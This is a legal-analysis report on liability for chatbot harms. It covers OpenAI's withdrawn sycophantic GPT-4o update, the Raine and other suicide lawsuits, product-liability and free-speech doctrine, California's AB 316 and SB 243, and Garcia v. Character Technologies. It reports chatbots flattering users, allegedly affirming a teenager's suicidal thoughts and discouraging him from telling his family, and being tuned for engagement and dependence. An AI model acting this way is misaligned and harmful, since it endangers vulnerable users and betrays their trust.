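OpenAI's tests before release missed this. The automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before a release. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company trusted the favourable numbers and launched anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

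Matthias's claim about control is weak here, because people at OpenAI chose the new score, overrode the testers and then reversed the update within days. The claim about foresight is only slightly stronger. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues had already found flattery in five leading AI assistants, and that human raters sometimes preferred a flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI's Model Spec had prohibited sycophancy since February 2025, but the company had no test for it. That was careless, and OpenAI can't claim that the problem was unimaginable.

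After OpenAI published its explanation, every developer that trained on user approval had notice of the risk. If Modelco trained a model that way in 2026 without testing for flattery, it would have almost no excuse.

The harm was harder to foresee than the flattery. OpenAI said it had not fully recognised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed that a chatbot that favours people's existing views doesn't push them to extremes on average. A developer could reasonably have expected silly compliments without expecting that a vulnerable person might die. But developers can no longer use that excuse either, because in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

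### How much of the gap remains

The simplest reply to Matthias is that people can be negligent about a machine they can't fully predict. They can test it for known faults, release it to a few users first, watch what happens and withdraw it quickly, all without knowing what it will say next. In Ruth's original case, Modelco's own tests had already shown that its model tended to invent figures.

Daniel Tigard goes further in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021). He thinks Matthias treats responsibility as a single thing with fixed conditions, whereas holding someone responsible involves several practices. We ask them to explain themselves, judge what their conduct shows about them, impose penalties and expect them to change. These practices are flexible enough to cover new technology, and Tigard thinks some can even extend to the machine, since we can correct it. His argument is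 convincing for companies, since it was reasonable to demand an explanation from OpenAI whether or not anyone there had intended the flattery. Extending it to machines is less convincing, because a bereaved parent who wants someone to answer for a death is unlikely to be satisfied by further training of the model.

There is still a small gap in responsibility. If a developer tested for every fault known to experts, released its model slowly and withdrew it at the first sign of trouble, the first person harmed by a new fault would have nobody to blame. The same is true of the first patient to suffer a side effect that no drug trial could have detected, and we don't usually conclude from this that our ideas of responsibility have failed. We say that nobody was at fault and then ask who should bear the cost.

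In "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions" (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the people and companies that build and use an AI system should answer for its risks. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and in their view an AI system has no intentions. They would either presume that it intends the foreseeable results of its actions or judge its conduct by an objective standard such as reasonable care. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

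This works well when there is an obvious human to compare the system with. Ruth would have a good claim if Pitchline had employed a financial adviser who called her scheme intelligent without looking into it, but no claim if a stranger on a train had said the same thing. A general-purpose chatbot is neither, although people use it as both, and the answer depends heavily on which comparison a court picks. The choice is easier when a company markets its chatbot as a source of expert advice.

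Blame may also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame when an automated system they only partly controlled fails. This person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew misread the situation. Public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

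Elish was mainly concerned with operators. But when nobody commissioned the persuasion, the nearest human is the person the system persuaded. They typed the questions and took the final step, and if they died, they can't give their own account. That is a good reason to be suspicious when a company's first explanation is that the user misused its product, although the user may sometimes be at fault.

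### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. The account below comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, and no court has yet tested its allegations.

Adam allegedly began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it about his anxiety within a few months. His parents allege that it affirmed his darkest thoughts, presented itself as understanding him better than his brother did, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family find out his plans. They say he was sending a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 and more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. They also allege that OpenAI's systems tracked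 this and that nobody intervened.

Their case against the company rests on how it designed ChatGPT and changed the model's rules. They allege that OpenAI's rules originally had ChatGPT refuse outright to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced that refusal with an instruction to give users who raised the subject a space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The model was also told not to encourage or enable self-harm, and the parents argue that it couldn't reliably follow both instructions. In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. The parents also object to features such as memory, humanlike warmth and flattery, which they say OpenAI designed to make users dependent.

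In calling Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", they directly deny that there is any responsibility gap. Their most contestable claim is that OpenAI's motive for changing the rule was to keep people talking. A flat refusal can also hurt someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts, and a company could have dropped it for that reason. The new instruction might still have been bad, since a model can respond kindly without continuing the conversation indefinitely.

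The dates also limit what the GPT-4o episode can prove. Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so that update played no part in his death. OpenAI's posts about the update show how the company tested its models, but his parents have to prove that the earlier version was already dangerous and that OpenAI knew or should have known. Plaintiffs in seven more suits, filed in November 2025, similarly allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). If such warnings exist in writing and the plaintiffs obtain them, they will be stronger evidence than anything OpenAI published afterwards.

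On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The post doesn't show when the company learned this.

### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility, arguing that he had misused ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using the service for suicide or self-harm, getting around its safety measures, and using it under the age of 18 without a parent's consent. OpenAI said Adam had avoided the safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as developing a fictional character. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to the filing, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information elsewhere, and had told ChatGPT that people close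 to him had ignored his cries for help.

The terms of use probably give OpenAI little protection as a contract, because minors can generally disown their contracts in California and the parents are suing partly for their own loss. The terms may even hurt OpenAI if it uses them as evidence of misuse. Under California law, misuse completely excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that it was unforeseeable, and OpenAI's ban on a use suggests that it foresaw that use.

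The hundred referrals are evidence both for and against OpenAI. They suggest that the safeguards often worked and that Adam knew where to find help. They also suggest that the system detected the danger about a hundred times and then carried on, and repeating a warning that often is not necessarily enough.

Adam's history is the most serious point, because it bears on causation. It isn't a defence on its own, since a victim's vulnerability generally doesn't excuse whoever harmed them. But if he would have died even if ChatGPT had behaved well, OpenAI did not cause his death.

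### The coordinated California cases

California allows one judge to manage similar lawsuits from different counties through a judicial council coordination proceeding. The judge handles the preliminary disputes together so that the parties don't argue the same points in multiple courts, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case.

In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy combined twelve cases against OpenAI into proceeding number 5431 on 3 February 2026 and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the coordination. The Raines, whose case was older than most of the others, opposed it, as did a bank suing over a killing. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) presents the order as a sign that such claims have moved from isolated complaints to large-scale litigation. The number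 of cases supports that description, but the judge did not rule on who was right.

The claims vary more than the publicity suggests. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents say that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide. Other plaintiffs survived and are suing for themselves. One of them, Hannah Madden, alleges that ChatGPT fed beliefs that led her to leave her job and go into debt, so her case is the closest to Ruth's. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes a newer case over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT. His family alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted, which makes theirs an unusually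 clear claim of persuasion that nobody asked for.

Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding. He approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. By 1 December there were 33 cases. There are no reports of a trial date, or of any ruling by Schulman on whether the claims are legally sound.

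### Product or service?

The families' main claims rely on *product liability*, the law on injuries from defective goods. Its attraction is *strict liability*, which makes a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it took reasonable care. Some people call product liability law "highly punitive", according to materials from George Mason University. The law traditionally covers products, not services. Someone injured by a lawnmower needs to prove that it was defective, whereas a claim against a gardener requires proof of carelessness.

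OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some precedent supports this argument, as courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article.

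The families reply that their complaint is about design. OpenAI builds ChatGPT once, as a standard item, and supplies it to hundreds of millions of people. Its engineers can change features such as ChatGPT's memory, its tone and its rule about ending conversations. The families' account seems the better description of how ChatGPT works. The law made manufacturers pay because they could find and fix a defect and spread its cost over every sale, while an injured customer could do neither. The same is true of OpenAI and its users. But each conversation is also unique and consists of words, and a court could reasonably leave such a large extension of strict liability to legislators.

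The cases could continue even if courts decided that ChatGPT is not a product, because negligence law covers services too. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* notes this verdict and argues that courts should go further and treat such features as products. If the coordinated cases are also decided on negligence, whether OpenAI was careless will matter more than whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

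### Duty, defect and causation

The Raines bring seven claims. The table shows roughly what California law requires for the main four.

| Claim | What the parents must prove | Must OpenAI have been careless? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, design | The design fell short of what ordinary users expect, or it contributed to the death and OpenAI can't show that its benefits outweighed its risks | No |
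| Strict liability, warnings | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew about or that experts could have known about | No |
| Negligence, design | OpenAI designed ChatGPT with less than reasonable care | Yes |
| Negligence, warnings | OpenAI failed to give a warning that a reasonable company would have given | Yes |

The others are a claim under the state's unfair competition law, a wrongful death claim for the family's own losses, and a survival action, which lets an estate pursue the claims the dead person could have brought.

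To prove negligence, the parents must first establish a *duty*. Companies normally owe a duty not to injure people through careless conduct, but the law is much less likely to require anyone to rescue a stranger. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him, saying the pastors should have referred him to professionals. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no such duty.

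OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT resembles those pastors, since it is a confidant with no medical licence. This comparison is a better defence against the allegation that OpenAI should have alerted someone than against the allegation that ChatGPT made Adam's condition worse, because a court can find that someone had no duty to prevent a death but did have a duty not to contribute to it. The parents therefore have a reason to emphasise what ChatGPT said over what it failed to do.

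A design defect is easier to establish if a safer design was available. The Raines say that OpenAI had one, because ChatGPT had previously refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to stop dangerous conversations. OpenAI can answer that song lyrics are easier to detect than despair, and that cutting people off would harm some of those whom ChatGPT comforts. A jury would have to weigh the safer design's benefits against its drawbacks. In California, once plaintiffs have shown that a design contributed to the injury, the manufacturer has to justify the design. California has applied this rule to ordinary products since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and it is close to the presumption that Hilbert recommends.

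*Causation* will probably be the hardest element to prove. The design must have been a substantial factor in the death, though not necessarily the only one, and it doesn't normally count if the death would have happened anyway. As with Ruth, the answer depends on the comparison. The Raines have to show that Adam would probably have lived if ChatGPT had kept its old rule, ended the conversations, or encouraged him to talk to his family. They don't have to show that he would have lived if ChatGPT had never existed. The chat logs are unusually good evidence of what he was thinking, but they can't show what he would have thought after a different reply. For the warning claims, the parents must also show that a warning would have changed what he or they did. Mathias's father said that the family had never worried about the technology, and testimony like that would help.

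OpenAI can also argue that the suicide was an intervening act, subject to the exceptions for illness and special duties covered earlier.

Strict product liability would do very little for Ruth. It generally covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law and to claims such as fraud and misrepresentation. The same limit on financial losses makes many negligence claims harder too. Ruth's best claim against the companies would therefore be that she relied on false information that somebody carelessly gave her. She can point to the invented returns in the version with Dana, but she could easily lose in the version with the flattering chatbot, because "bold and intelligent" is only an opinion.

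### Free speech

American courts are reluctant to hold people liable for harm caused by words, which are what ChatGPT produces. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia, ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because they are technical tools, more like a compass. A chatbot could fall into either category, since asking it to explain Stoicism is like reading a book, while relying on it to calculate a dose is more like using a chart.

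Two California cases on persuasion are closer. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing after him forced a motorist off the road, killing the motorist. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station and gave little attention to its free-speech argument. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne sued the singer and his record company. The California Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the songs were protected expression that did not urge any listener to act immediately.

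Osbourne recorded one song for a general audience and knew nothing about the young man. ChatGPT allegedly replied to Adam personally, hundreds of times a day, after he had revealed that he was suicidal. This is much closer to the conduct in *Carter*, where the court punished sustained pressure on one vulnerable person. However, Carter was a human who knew what she was doing, whereas OpenAI's employees had probably never read Adam's messages. The analogy therefore supports holding the company liable only if the court can find liability without a human speaker.

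It is also unclear whose speech the output would be. OpenAI could argue that it expresses itself through how it trains the model, or that users have a right to receive information regardless of who wrote it. Early in *Garcia*, the judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. OpenAI has also raised free speech as a defense in a suit over a shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the plaintiff's reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct.

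A design claim may avoid part of this problem, because a rule that required a break after several hours, or a check on the user's age, would apply whatever the chatbot was discussing. A rule that made companies pay whenever a chatbot discussed death would suppress a great deal of valuable conversation. The Raines' objection to flattery is hard to classify as a claim about either design or content, since flattery is a design choice that appears only in the chatbot's words.

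### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that *another* party provided, so people defamed on Facebook normally have to sue the person who wrote the post. OpenAI has relied on Section 230 in *Raine*.

The statute doesn't protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT wrote its replies to Adam; they weren't copied from something a person had written. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that a system that generates new content goes beyond what the statute protects, and two of the statute's original sponsors in Congress have taken the same view.

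The best argument for OpenAI is that a model's output comes from text that other people wrote, in its training data and in the user's prompts. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a website accurately, but weak when it composes a personal message, much as a columnist can't pass responsibility for a column to the books she has read. These are still arguments, not court rulings, and the plaintiffs' own lawyers acknowledged in their 2025 memorandum to the Superior Court of California that there was a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots.

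### California's AB 316 and SB 243

California's legislature has addressed one version of the responsibility gap. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Pitchline and Modelco therefore can't avoid liability in a Californian court by arguing that the chatbot acted on its own.

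Under AB 316, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Modelco could still try to prove Matthias's claim that nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour, but it would need evidence about that behaviour, not just the general fact that the model learns. The law also creates no new duty, so Ruth must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Whether it applies to deaths before 2026, such as Adam's, is open to argument.

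SB 243 took effect on the same day and does create duties. It covers *companion chatbots*, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

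This makes part of a negligence case much simpler, because a plaintiff can point to a missing protocol instead of arguing about what a reasonable company would have done. It helps less when the company had a protocol that failed. A company may satisfy much of the statute even if its chatbot refers someone to a crisis line and then resumes an eight-hour conversation about dying. The three-hour reminder also applies only when the company knows the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to check users' ages carefully unless other laws require it.

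Adam's parents can't base a claim on duties that didn't exist when he died. Mathias Habib died after the duties took effect, but his family would have to show that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot and that the statute protects a user in Lebanon. The statute probably wouldn't help Ruth in her original case, because it excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, and that likely includes Pitchline's sales assistant.

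### The state attorneys general

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight filed separately, but they use the same outside lawyers and their filings share long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

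The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states allege ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states say the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings contributed to a false appearance of safety. They also say OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

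OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said that no system can be perfect and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The article also reports that a similar consumer-protection strategy had won $942 million from Meta.

This strategy avoids several of the families' difficulties. A state suing over deceptive marketing can usually seek penalties without proving that the deception caused a particular death. It doesn't matter whether ChatGPT is a product, because a company can advertise a service deceptively too. Section 230 is much less of an obstacle, because the states are mainly suing over OpenAI's own statements about ChatGPT. The First Amendment doesn't protect those statements if they are misleading advertising. Because the claims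 focus on what OpenAI said about ChatGPT, a state could win even if nobody at the company had foreseen any harmful replies, provided that the company had promised more safety than it had grounds for.

But the states would be holding OpenAI responsible for what it said about ChatGPT, and only indirectly for what ChatGPT said to anyone. A developer that promised nothing, or warned clearly that its model flatters people, would be harder to hold responsible this way, even if its model were worse. Penalties normally go to the state. Some consumer laws also let an attorney general recover money for customers, but usually only what they paid for the service or lost through the deception. Ruth's subscription might have cost $20 a month. To recover her $100,000, she would have to show that a false promise about the chatbot had led her to trust what it told her about the scheme.

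## How is responsibility split between the company that runs the chatbot and the company that built the model?

In her original case, Ruth has to work out whether Pitchline or Modelco made the mistake. Pitchline can truthfully say that Modelco built a model that makes up figures, and Modelco can truthfully reply that Pitchline switched off the warning. The families suing over ChatGPT don't have this problem, because OpenAI is both developer and deployer.

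### What each company controls

The company that built the model (the developer) decides what it learns by choosing the training data and the kinds of answer to reward. It also tests the model before release and decides when a new version should replace the old one. The company that runs the chatbot (the deployer) writes the standing instructions, chooses the audience, checks ages, displays warnings and monitors conversations.

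One company can often limit a problem that started with the other. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The chatbot tended to go wrong in long conversations, so within days Microsoft limited them to five exchanges. Microsoft had not trained the underlying model and didn't have to retrain it to impose this limit.

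Often, though, one company knows about a danger and the other can stop it. Modelco may not know that anyone uses its model to sell investments to pensioners, and Pitchline, which can see who its customers are contacting, doesn't have Modelco's test results, so somebody has to pass the information on. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the Bing chatbot too quickly. If it did, Microsoft had much less excuse for being surprised. But the developer and the deployer may both prefer silence, because bad test results put customers off, and a deployer that has read them must either act on them or explain later why it didn't.

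A developer that hosts its model keeps some control after release. Modelco could correct the tendency in an update, though an update can also introduce a fault that Pitchline has had no chance to test for. Modelco could also look for signs of abuse or end Pitchline's access. A developer gives up nearly all of this control if it publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies.

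Modelco is still responsible for the risks it knew about when it published the weights. If anything, it should test more carefully before publishing, since it can't correct the copies others hold afterwards. But it has a good defense against complaints that it failed to act after publication. Pitchline's responsibility grows correspondingly, because it can retrain the model itself and can no longer say that only Modelco could have fixed it.

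### The company the customer dealt with: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A customer usually sees only the company that runs the chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew to Toronto and back at full price and applied within a week of booking the first flight, but did not get the reduction.

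In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

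Air Canada gave no evidence about what kind of chatbot it was using, so the tribunal decided the case without considering whether another company had built the chatbot. This helps an injured customer, who can recover damages from the company that runs the chatbot. That company can pursue its supplier separately.

The decision is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly, relying on contract terms without producing the contract. The case also differs from Ruth's because Air Canada was selling its own tickets. The tribunal based the airline's duty of care on its relationship with a consumer. Ruth was buying from Dana, who was Pitchline's customer, so the decision supports a claim against Dana at least as well as one against Pitchline.

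The Moffatt decision does help Ruth on one point. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Pitchline would have little basis for complaining that Ruth didn't check its assistant's figures, because it had removed the message telling her to do so. Her bank's advice is different because it came from outside Pitchline and gave her a separate reason for caution.

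### An open model, retrained: the Chai case

The Belgian man mentioned at the start of this report was using a chatbot called Eliza on an app called Chai. Vice reported in 2023 that the app ran on a version of GPT-J, a model that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had published in 2021 for anyone to use for free. The company that runs Chai had retrained the model.

One of Chai's founders told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because his own company had made the chatbot more emotional, fun and engaging. Deployers rarely volunteer this. The company's researchers had described similar work in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023). They trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, and used it to choose among possible answers from EleutherAI's GPT-J. In tests on the app, this lengthened conversations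 by up to 70 percent.

That shows how much a deployer can change a model, though it doesn't prove that the same technique shaped Eliza's messages, and no court has decided who was responsible for the man's death. EleutherAI supplied a general model that could continue almost any text, and warned in the model's published description against using it with the public without further training, supervision or moderation. Chai turned it into a companion, optimised it to hold people's attention and offered it to lonely people. Chai therefore took over part of the developer's role and should bear most of the responsibility for the chatbot's manner.

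EleutherAI would be more exposed if the harmful behaviour had come from the original, unmodified model. Modelco is in that position because its model already tended to invent figures before Pitchline used it.

### Suing the supplier of a part

New York's highest court faced a similar question about a car wheel in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916). The wooden wheel collapsed and threw Donald MacPherson out of his car. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and had sold the car to a dealer, not to MacPherson. The court still held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weak wood. Judge Benjamin Cardozo left open whether MacPherson could have sued the wheel's manufacturer.

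American courts have since allowed claims against the maker of a component in two situations. The maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and doing so made the product defective. A firm that supplies a sound engine isn't liable merely because someone fits it to a boat that is too small, but it may be liable if its engineers helped design the boat.

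*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent attempt to apply these rules to a chatbot. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and died by suicide ten months later. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he had become dependent on a character based on one from *Game of Thrones* and had believed it was real. She sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

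According to the allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Google's connection with the app was unusually close. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the language model LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start their own company. In 2023 Google began supplying the new company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model, and it rehired both founders.

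### What the judge decided in May 2025

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had examined the evidence. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The design claims included Garcia's complaints that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users block indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. The distinction leaves a good deal unsettled in practice, because some behavior, such as the characters' insistence that they were real people, was a matter of both design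 and words.

The judge accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But the defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they did at that stage. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company that leaves a decision to an AI system has made an expressive choice. Under this reasoning, companies that argue nobody chose the chatbot's words weaken their claim that those words are anyone's expression.

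Google argued that the app contained none of its parts. Conway agreed that Google would not be a component maker if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computer chips. If true, these allegations were enough to support a claim that Google had supplied a component and helped to build it into the app. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its output.

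Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Google's researchers had allegedly reported the dangers of LaMDA, which could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. And unlike Twitter in *Taamneh*, Google had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies.

Her reliance on computing power is the least convincing part of the reasoning. Every large chatbot needs specialised chips, and a company that rents them out normally has no influence over what the chatbot says. She herself cited a case in which working with a carmaker on the seats did not make a seat manufacturer responsible for the car's design. The allegation that the model began at Google is a much better reason to treat Google as a component maker, but it is also the one Google disputed most directly. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI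 Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that Google had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it".

None of this establishes that anyone was at fault. Conway did not find that the app was defective, that it caused Sewell's death, or that Google had built any part of it. Garcia would have had to prove each of these at trial. But a plaintiff who gets past this stage normally gains access to a company's internal documents, which is how Ruth would find out about Modelco's tests.

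Modelco would have a weaker defence than Google on one point, because nobody disputes that its model is inside Pitchline's assistant. Ruth could therefore rely on the first of the two rules and argue that the model itself was defective, without having to show that Modelco helped design the assistant.

### The settlement

In January 2026, before any trial, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's. Fortune (2026) reported that they didn't disclose the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

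Because the settlement terms are secret, outsiders can't tell how the two companies divided the cost. Companies settle for many reasons, such as avoiding bad publicity and keeping documents private, so the settlement is not evidence that Google was a component maker. Other courts can still use Conway's reasoning, but they have no verdict or appeal decision to follow.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

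Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company described its business as unsustainable even without the lawsuits. As of August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

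Sewell's mother could treat Character Technologies as both the developer and the deployer of the model he used. The company later saved money by retraining open-weight models instead of building its own. Someone harmed by the app in 2026 might therefore also have to consider the developer that published the weights, which may have had no dealings with Character Technologies.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The two bids together equal about six months of the company's losses at the August rate. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists the court hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, so neither is final yet.

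If the company that runs the chatbot files for bankruptcy, the filing automatically halts most lawsuits against it. People with injury claims usually rank as unsecured creditors, behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. A family still waiting for settlement money could have the same rank. Liability insurance may help if the company had a policy that covers what its chatbot said.

Suing the new owner may not work either. In the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which would normally stop people from suing the buyer over harm that happened before the sale. The buyer would still be responsible for its own conduct after the sale, so if it kept a dangerous design, it could not blame the previous owner for injuries to new users.

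People who never received proper notice may be an exception. In 2009 General Motors sold its business in bankruptcy on similar terms. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the sale did not block claims by owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew about the fault and hadn't notified them properly. Character Technologies has told the court that its 163 million users are not creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*). A user who discovered an injury later might argue that a blog post was not enough, though companies don't have to write individually to claimants they can't identify.

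State officials have objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale on other grounds. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) argues that, before the sale, the court should find out how the company built its models and whether it had the right to use the data. The company says no data from under-18s' accounts will go to the new owner, but deleting a child's account doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the child's conversations.

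The deployer's bankruptcy does not usually stop lawsuits against a developer or another supplier. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't wipe out claims against parties who aren't bankrupt unless the claimants consent. A developer in Google's position could therefore end up as the only defendant able to pay. State rules, explained in a later section, determine whether it must also cover the deployer's share.

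### Contracts between the companies

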